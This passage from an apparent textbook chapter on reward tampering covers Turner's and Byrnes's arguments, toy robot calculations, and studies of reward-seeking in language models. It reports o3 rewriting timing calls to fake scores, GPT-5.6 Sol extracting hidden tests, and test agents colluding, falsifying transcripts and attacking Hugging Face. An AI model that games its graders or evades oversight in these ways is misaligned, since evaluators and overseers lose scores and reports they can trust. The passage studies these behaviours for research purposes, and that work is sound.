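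From the outside, a robot with a faulty model looks much like the one that only covered its sensor. Both stand idle in a dirty room, but a faulty model can cause this without a reward signal or any tampering. Everitt and Hutter expect such failures to be fairly benign, because an agent with false expectations usually just becomes ineffective. That seems right for a vacuum cleaner, but Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives a less reassuring example. Someone who wants to dry their hair mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, and so might shoot themselves.

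## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

Ring and Orseau define their reinforcement-learning agent as one that maximises the reward it observes. A trained policy comes with no such definition, so people have to find out what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

### From training on reward to wanting reward

The inference that an agent trained on reward will want reward has four premises:

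1. The training algorithm makes behaviour more likely when high reward follows it.
2. After enough training, the policy therefore collects close to the highest possible reward in its training environment.
3. A policy that reliably collects that much reward does so because it aims at reward.
4. The policy keeps this aim in new situations, including those where it could get reward without doing the task.

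If all four hold, the agent will abandon the task whenever it finds an easier way to the reward.

The first premise describes what the update rules do, and the third doesn't follow from it. Policy-gradient training taught the two-square robot to suck first by changing only two preference numbers. Neither number represents reward, so the robot collects the maximum reward without aiming at it. The second premise can also fail, because an agent learns only from the actions it tries.

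### Turner's objection

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against this inference with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimiser who likes pizza would choose the brain's reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

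Turner argues that each update strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses probably strengthen computations for recognising rubbish, grabbing it and carrying it to the bin. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button if it later worked out that the button causes the updates. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of updates. A robot that cares about rubbish also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and neglect rubbish.

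He also rejects an appeal to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms reach the best policy for a reward function. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using the values of the states that can follow it. If a drug on the other side of the world brings a huge reward, the estimates eventually lead the agent to set off for it from wherever it is. Real agents do not meet the conditions of these theorems, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

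Suppose the policy-gradient robot has learned to clean, and covers the room sensor with the photograph in only one episode in a million. Covering the sensor earns a reward of 20 instead of 18, but the robot has only about a 1 per cent chance of doing it even once in 10,000 episodes. If it does, one update with a step size of 0.1 raises the probability of covering the sensor to about 1.5 in a million.

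Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, though people often claim that it must. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it did not produce people who care above all about genetic fitness. Training also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as much as it selects for reward.

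The objection also concerns what reward means. A utility function ranks outcomes, but Turner argues that reward only changes the policy, so designers shouldn't read it as a measure of how good outcomes are. Shaping rewards support this view, since the designer who gave the robot 1.1 for its first suck wanted it to learn faster and had no view about what that suck was worth. Some critics accept the mechanism and think the rest is a dispute about words. They distinguish the target of the training algorithm, which can be reward, from the target of the policy it produces.

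Turner's claim is narrower than his slogan. In a note added in 2023, he restricted it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not build in a planner. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, and he expects trained agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. He also suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That is close to failing his own test, although he doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal.

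### Whether selection favours reward-seeking

Turner's critics reply that a policy that understands its situation and does whatever it expects to earn reward will outscore one that tries to complete the task. Their scores differ only where the reward doesn't match success at the task. Suppose a coding model trains on 100 problems, and the tests for five of them reject correct code. A model that solves every problem correctly passes 95, while one that works out what the tests check and writes code to match passes all 100. Training will then push towards the second model, even if only weakly.

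Training on varied tasks adds to the pressure on an agent to pursue reward. Only mazes strengthen its skill at solving mazes, and only sonnets strengthen its skill at writing sonnets, but both could strengthen a habit of working out what earns reward. Turner accepts this, but notes that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

Training may not produce a behaviour even if that behaviour would earn more reward. Similarly, a wolf with a rifle would catch more prey, but no series of small mutations leads from wolves to rifles. Turner originally thought that training was unlikely to reach reward-seeking, because an agent at the start of training has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. That argument is fair for an agent that starts from random parameters but poor for a language model, which has already learned from a vast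 amount of human text, including descriptions of reinforcement learning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this. Such a model can think about reward from the first episode, and training may strengthen those thoughts. He now says that the question has to be settled by evidence.

Developers also do some of the selecting when they compare algorithms, training environments and saved versions of a model and keep those that score well. So a released system may fit its reward closely even if no policy along the way sought it. This is a good reason to expect the system to get high reward and to exploit flaws that its developers overlooked. It does not support the third premise, because developers who choose by score cannot tell why a policy scored well.

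### Agents that predict reward

Model-based agents look like a harder case for Turner, because they choose plans by predicted reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, considers an agent that has to learn its reward model from experience because it cannot query the real reward function about imagined situations. He pictures it as a planner with desires, plus a simple-minded demon that edits those desires whenever they fail to match the reward. He argues that such an agent is certainly trying to do something, but generally not to "maximise the reward signal". The planner wants whatever the demon has made it desire, which might be food or friendship.

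A trained agent can come to want reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, where reward is all it cares about. He expects the weak kind to be more likely, partly because credit assignment acts only on errors in predicting reward, a property he calls "finders keepers". Once a desire for candy predicts the reward from candy, no error remains, so the agent may learn about the neural signals involved without coming to want them.

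Suppose the two-square robot plans with a reward model that adds c for each clean square and s for each square the sensor reads as clean. It learned about floors first, so c = 1 and s = 0. When it later learns how the sensor works, the model already predicts every reward from the clean squares, so the prediction error is zero and s stays at 0.

The photograph then falls over the sensor by accident while both squares are dirty. The model predicts a reward of 0, but the agent receives 2. A standard error-correcting rule with step size 0.1 raises s by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 and leaves c unchanged, because no square is clean. If such accidents keep happening between periods of ordinary cleaning, the weights move towards c = 0 and s = 1, the only pair that predicts the reward correctly in both cases.

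Suppose the weights s and c always add up to 1. Over ten steps, ordinary cleaning then scores 18 whatever the weights, while covering the sensor and then cleaning scores 20s + 16c. The robot therefore leaves the sensor alone when s is below one half. When s is above one half, it covers the sensor but still cleans the floor, which is a weak wireheading drive. Cleaning becomes worthless to it only at s = 1.

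Byrnes's later post *Reward Function Design* has examples of both outcomes. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their reward function would rate the drug highly. They decide using learned values, which have not been updated by any experience of the drug. But Byrnes warns that continued updating tends to fit an agent's motivations to the reward function too well, until the agent exploits errors in that function. On his account, whether a planner seeks reward depends on what it has experienced and how long the updating continues.

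### A choice that separates the positions

High reward in training is no evidence of whether an agent pursues the task or the reward, because both kinds of agent behave alike wherever the task and the reward coincide. Under Turner's definition, one can test which the agent pursues by offering it reward without the task, or the task without reward.

An awkward consequence of his definition is that a robot that has learned to cover the room sensor counts as preferring reward to a clean floor, at least in that room, even though it may only have a habit of reaching for the photograph. To tell whether the robot is pursuing reward or acting out of habit, an experimenter has to change how reward is obtained and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

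| | A new way to get reward without the task | The old exploit stops paying, and the agent knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that pursues the task | Ignores it | Never used the exploit |
| Agent with a habit of exploiting rewards | Uses it if it resembles the old exploit | Keeps using it until retrained |
| Agent that pursues reward | Uses it | Stops |

In the Apollo Research and OpenAI study *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores or monitors the model. They hold that this degree can differ from one kind of task to another, so a model might think about graders when it writes code and about the user when it chats.

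### Training that rewards exploits

Some experiments that appear to show tampering show neither habit nor pursuit of reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave small gridworld agents an action that tampers with their own reward and trained them with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The study counted an agent as a tamperer if it took this action more than five times in an episode. But episodes lasted more than 600 steps, and an agent acting at random would take the action about 91 times in 640 steps. The trained agents took it less often than that in some runs and more often in others. Their choices also stayed close to random. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 at the end of training, and the maximum for seven actions is 1.95. The agents had failed to learn the task at all, and the study itself warns against the summary "PPO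 learns to tamper".

Language models do learn to exploit rewards. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where cheating could earn reward. They then tested it on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. On one set of these tasks, the model hacked the tests in 38 per cent of attempts, up from 3 per cent.

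They also trained versions of the model beforehand to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. Those versions still learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the hacking. Hacking spread unevenly to other tasks. In the original model, it rose only slightly on a second set of coding tasks and on short written tasks with an exploitable scoring rule.

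By the test above, this is a learned habit. The models picked up exploits on tasks where exploits were rewarded, and used them mainly on similar tasks. Nobody changed what was rewarded and then told the models about the change, so the models may be pursuing reward, but the result gives no particular reason to think so.

A second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. They rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. Over 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to the maths versions rose from 8 to 82 per cent, while the rate for plain requests barely changed. The model could have learned a habit tied to maths problems, or worked out which answers the judge would reward. The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. Before 92 per cent of their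 harmful answers, the constitution-trained versions argued that the rules did not cover the case, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the original model. Such arguments lead the model to the rewarded answer without mentioning reward, much as Turner would predict.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Carson Denison and colleagues, 2024) investigated language models that edited their own reward code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training. Højmark and colleagues cite both studies to support the warning that a reward-seeker may eventually try to seize control of the reward process. The warning is reasonable, but a model can edit reward code for the same reason it edits a unit test, because training has taught it to change whatever keeps it from passing. An edit counts as pursuing reward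 only if the model would leave the code alone when editing it no longer increased its reward.

The Anthropic study found that rewarding models for behaviour their developers did not intend can lead to misconduct on quite different prompts. Højmark and colleagues explain this by saying that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. Another possibility is that rewarded cheating makes a model more inclined to cheat in general, in which case it may misbehave even where no reward is on offer. Such general misconduct is evidence for Turner's claim that reward shapes character, but only weak evidence that the model wants reward. Højmark and colleagues also say that developers can partly prevent the spread with inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between the behaviour they ask for and the behaviour they reward.

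### Models that reason about their graders

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some of it concerns reward. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined this in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, such as hidden tests or monitors. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

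Metagaming increased over that stretch, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although training had included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in an environment where reasoning length stayed about the same. In one transcript, the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

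Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint, a version saved near the end of this stretch, with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Environment | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Questions where a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

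In a third environment, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the large drop in the first row means the model stopped thinking about oversight or stopped writing those thoughts down.

These results refute the idea that trained models have no thoughts about reward for an update to strengthen, but they do not show that the models pursue it. As metagaming rose, the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change in the survey environment examined most closely in the post, and successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very low.

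A follow-up post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, comes closer to Turner's choice. The prompt asks the model for one kind of number, odd or even, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards the other kind, so following the hint earns reward but fails the task. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3, and most changes to the wording did not remove this tendency. It still followed the hint when the researchers encoded it in Brainfuck, a nearly unreadable programming language. It sometimes did so even after they told it that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning whenever it did. In some of the latter cases, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat was a bluff.

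This is better evidence that the model pursues reward than any number of hacked unit tests, because a habit learned from coding exploits probably wouldn't include decoding a hint to print an odd number. But it is still unclear how the model understood the prompt. In its reasoning, the model considered nearly every possible interpretation and sometimes concluded that the developers really wanted it to exploit the hint. If it sincerely believed that, it was attempting the task as it understood it.

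### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues avoid that problem by leaving the grader out of the prompt. They fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model cannot simply copy the behaviour. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure compares the two copies:

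Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − logit R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

Here f is a feature of the model's behaviour, such as double quotation marks in code, R is the rate at which f appears, and logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The opposing authority is needed because a model told only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

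Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training of that model.

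They then applied it to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, again before safety training, fine-tuning 36 copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on one agentic task, but uncertain on two other sets.

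Quotation marks are harmless, so a further experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
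| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

People quote the 87 per cent figure, but it is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any documents, and a model that breaks its promise in that condition both completes the task and gets the reward. The second row is closer to Turner's choice. There, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91 per cent of the time and so left the task unfinished, although the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted it done. The documents may account for part of that result, because they discuss honesty at length and made the early checkpoint break its promise less often in both conditions. But they don't easily explain why the late checkpoint's behaviour depended so much more than the early one's on which choice the grader rewarded. A second test,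 in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar contrast between the checkpoints.

The study also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. When given new beliefs about a grader's taste in Python style, the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points instead of 2. The documents never mentioned the exploits, and if the models had learned only a habit of editing test files, the new beliefs should have made little difference. Training on exploits therefore seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general, though to very different degrees.

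Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore affected which actions the model chose.

This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce pursuit of reward, and it counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive. But the trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, before safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. The method also compares only the authorities the researchers chose, so something they left out could influence the model more than the grader does.

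It also can't reveal why a model wants its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which wants approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which wants it in order to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Commenters on the toy-environment post disagree about which kind the late o3 checkpoint was. One argues that a model with a hidden goal would not pursue reward so openly, because doing so would expose it. The post's author answers that ordinary cheating rarely delays a release or leads to retraining, so a model with such a goal would risk little by cheating, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model doesn't help, because questions about reward prompt long reasoning about what the questioner hopes to hear. The two kinds would behave differently only once graders had lost all power over the model,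 because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to please them.

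## When the agent can reach the test that scores it

Developers and outside testers measure how good a trained system is by setting it tasks and scoring the results. An evaluation score is the nearest modern counterpart of the textbook's performance measure, because people outside the agent choose the standard and apply it to what the agent did. They don't have to show the agent its score or use the score to train it. A tester who later finds that the agent cheated on a run can change the score to 0, whereas a false reward used in training has already changed the policy.

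Unlike M, however, a scorer has a location. It is usually a program that runs on some machine and takes its input from somewhere. Suppose a tester judges the two-square robot by how many steps it needs to clean the room, and the step counter runs on the robot's own computer. Without tampering, the robot needs at least 3 steps, but if it resets the counter, it can score 1 whatever the state of the floor. Although training is over and the robot no longer receives a reward, its score can go wrong in the same places as a reward.

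### Tampering with the stopwatch

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, found a real case of this in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) summarised METR's findings in the report released with the model, and wrote that o3 tried reward hacking in roughly 1 per cent of all task attempts. The Decoder, a news site, reported 1 to 2 per cent.

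Neither average shows how much the rate varied between tasks. One task asked o3 to make an operation on a graphics chip run as fast as possible. The score depended on the measured running time, and o3 had access to the timer, as the robot had to its step counter. METR detected successful tampering with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, or about 21 per cent. In some of these, o3 replaced the calls to the timing functions so that they would record almost no time.

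METR scored the successful hacks as 0. There were so few that this probably made little difference to o3's overall result, unless they were concentrated in the tasks that mattered most. In an evaluation a year later, the result depended on how such hacks were scored.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to the Transformer news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

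METR (2026) defines cheating as improving evaluation performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

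The estimate of the time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An example shows why the gap can be so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheats count as failures, 70 per cent if they count as successes, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the tester discards them. The estimated time horizon will therefore tend to be below 20 hours in the first case, above it in the second and close to it in the third. If the model also cheats in every attempt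 at the 40-hour tasks, discarding the cheats leaves no data at that length, and the estimate has to come from shorter tasks.

Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The 11.3-hour figure seems the most reliable, but it depends on METR having found all the cheating, because any cheating attempt it missed still counts as a success. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

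The three treatments also measure different things. Counting cheats as failures makes sense for a customer who wants working software, because a stolen answer is no use to them. But METR is assessing danger, so it also wants to know what the model could do at its best, and a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't fix this if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because the remaining tasks are then the easier ones. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts in the surrounding software can affect how often a model cheats. A different prompt could therefore change the score even if the model stayed the same.

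METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it understood this review to be about confidential information and that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

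### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it used any other route.

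Working at OpenAI's offices, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

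Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as specified. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken through the intended flaw, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether a target can be. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got the answer the wrong way.

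OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer that didn't exist, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the scorer worked. Stealing solutions seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had none.

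### What the agents wanted

The stolen answers that the agents did not submit are the most interesting evidence about motive. An agent that submitted stolen answers only out of habit would have submitted these too. The agents withheld them because they expected the grader to reject them. Their behaviour therefore depended on their beliefs about the grader, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking.

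But Højmark and colleagues changed what their models believed and compared the results. Nobody did this at OpenAI in July, so there was no comparison group of agents told that nobody would read their transcripts. The instructions also make the case hard to interpret. They described which solutions would pass, so an agent might have thought satisfying the scorer was part of its task. It could hardly have thought the same of the attack, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway.

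Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could have ruined their own attempts, to learn something useful to the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this if it still had a good chance of passing. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were running out of budget or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that received an assignment from another agent may have taken it as an instruction.

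Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent explain in its written reasoning why it wanted to alter its transcript, the stated aim was to trick the automated scorer, not to deceive people. The agents didn't try to disguise this reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the agents may never have learned to worry about who reads it.

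The transcripts also have limits as evidence. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators mainly read transcripts from those that had used the message board, so their figures do not show how an average agent behaves. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These copies often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the copies lied.

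The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR has called for inquiries that also cover this, and The Decoder asks whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour. Without an answer, the incident is good evidence that these agents would go to great lengths to pass a test, but much weaker evidence that they wanted reward, especially as the runs were an evaluation rather than training. Models rewarded for exploits in training can learn to look for exploits elsewhere, and agents that had learned this might behave much like agents that wanted reward.

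### A faulty test that no agent touched

ExploitGym was defective before any agent saw it, because it included impossible tasks. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, had similar defects, and it became a standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault that was reported and fixed in a public software project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must repair the code so that it passes all the tests, which the model never sees. Here M is whether the model has fixed the reported fault, and the score is whether the tests pass.

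OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of the problems, which comes to 82:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and rejected code that worked. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair failed unless the model happened to choose the same name.
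- In 26, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had dealt with three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous defects.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 problems make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. The audit also provides little evidence about the opposite error, tests that accept bad code, because o3 would have passed most problems with such tests.

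Models did have some prior knowledge of the problems, because the projects are public and developers train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Bad tests lowered the scores while memory raised them, and nobody could separate the two effects from the total score alone.

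None of this involved tampering. The tests that wrongly rejected repairs ran as written, like the reward function of the elevator that ignored the upper floors, so moving them to a more secure machine would not have changed the results. The remedy is to write better tests, which has proved difficult. In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

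### Keeping the score out of reach

Testers try to keep a score independent of the agent by hiding the tests, running the scorer on another machine and having people review the results.

Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code just to fit them. But an agent that may submit work several times can learn about the tests from the responses. Even if each response is only "pass" or "fail", twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. Hiding the tests also makes unfair ones harder for an honest agent to pass, since it can't discover an arbitrary function name that a test requires. Nor does it stop a model from using solutions it has already seen, and models had seen some of the solutions to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately, which reduces this risk but costs more.

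A separate machine would have protected the stopwatch from o3, but the scoring program on that machine would still need input from the agent's side. In the two-square room, the robot could still cover the sensor if the counting program ran in another building. The July agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases they found were small tests, but a remote scorer that relied on those transcripts would have received false information. The machines also have to be separate in practice, and OpenAI had mistakenly believed that its agents were isolated from one another.

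Human review can correct a score after the agent has finished, as METR did when it marked cheats as failures, but it is expensive and reviewers miss things. Three experts checked every problem when OpenAI first assembled SWE-bench Verified, and the later audit still found the 82 defective ones. The July investigation involved far too much material for three people to read.

The prospect of review also changes what agents do. The July agents didn't submit their stolen answers because they believed their transcripts would be checked, but the same belief led them to study how to falsify transcripts. An agent may behave well only when it expects someone to look, as in the absent-supervisor gridworld. METR therefore finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI's monitoring caught the misconduct and OpenAI reported it. METR might worry more about a future model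 that showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a conventional test before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or hides its misconduct, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

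## Treating the reward as evidence about the performance measure

Separate machines, hidden tests and human reviewers are all attempts to keep a score where the agent can't change it. Stuart Russell, one of the textbook's two authors, would rather change how the agent interprets the score. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he argues that the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning is wrong because "reward signals are not actual rewards". On this view, a reward signal is something a person does, like a nod or a frown, that gives the machine information about the true reward, which the person knows and the machine doesn't. An agent built on this view has no reason to forge the signal, because doing so would lose that information without changing the true reward. Russell claims in a shorter set of slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, that this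 approach avoids wireheading.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of people who press a reward button when a machine puts an apricot on a plate. A capable machine could also get the reward by making a fake apricot, taking the button or rewiring the sensor. Russell's proposal leaves the machine able to do all of these things but is meant to remove its reason for doing them.

The argument works only if the agent can tell when the channel has stopped carrying information and believes that the information is about something beyond the channel.

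### The robot with two hypotheses

Suppose the two-square robot is unsure what its designer values. Under the floor hypothesis, each clean square is worth one point per step, as in M. Under the reading hypothesis, each square that the room sensor reads as clean is worth one point per step. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to the reading hypothesis.

While the sensor is uncovered and accurate, the two hypotheses give every state the same value, so no reading can be evidence for one over the other. The robot's p is unchanged after a year of cleaning, so its choice depends on its prior.

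| Plan for ten steps | Value if the floor counts | Value if the reading counts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean as fast as possible | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Cover the sensor, then do nothing | 0 | 20 | 20p |
| Cover the sensor, then clean | 16 | 20 | 16 + 4p |

If the robot must choose between the first two plans, it covers the sensor only if p is above 0.9. Adding the third plan lowers that threshold to 0.5, because a robot that cleans after covering the sensor loses little if the floor turns out to be what matters. So doubt about the objective doesn't always stop the robot from covering the sensor. But any doubt does lead it to clean the floor, because the third plan beats the second for every p below 1.

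The protection is much weaker if the robot can inflate the number. Suppose the second hypothesis is that the delivered number is what matters, however it was produced, and the robot can rewrite the counting program to return 1,000 at every step. Rewriting the program and then cleaning is worth 16 on the first hypothesis and 10,000 on the second, which beats honest cleaning once p exceeds about one in 5,000. A designer who relies on Russell's argument should therefore set a low upper limit on what the agent thinks a reward could be worth.

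If a robot that understands the sensor tries the photograph, the reading won't help it decide between the hypotheses, because the covered sensor reads two clean squares whichever is true. The designer's reaction is more informative. Suppose the designer would tear the photograph down 95 per cent of the time if the floor counts, but only 5 per cent if the reading counts. A robot that starts with p at 0.5 and sees the designer tear it down should lower p to 0.05.

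### Assistance games

Assistance games make this kind of inference the agent's main task. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. The value of θ is drawn at random at the start, and only the human sees it. Both players try to maximise the expected discounted sum of R, but the assistant must choose its actions based only on the history of states and actions.

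If the assistant has a model π_H(a_H | s, θ) of how a person with goal θ behaves, it can update its beliefs after each human action by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | history, a_H) ∝ P(θ | history) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

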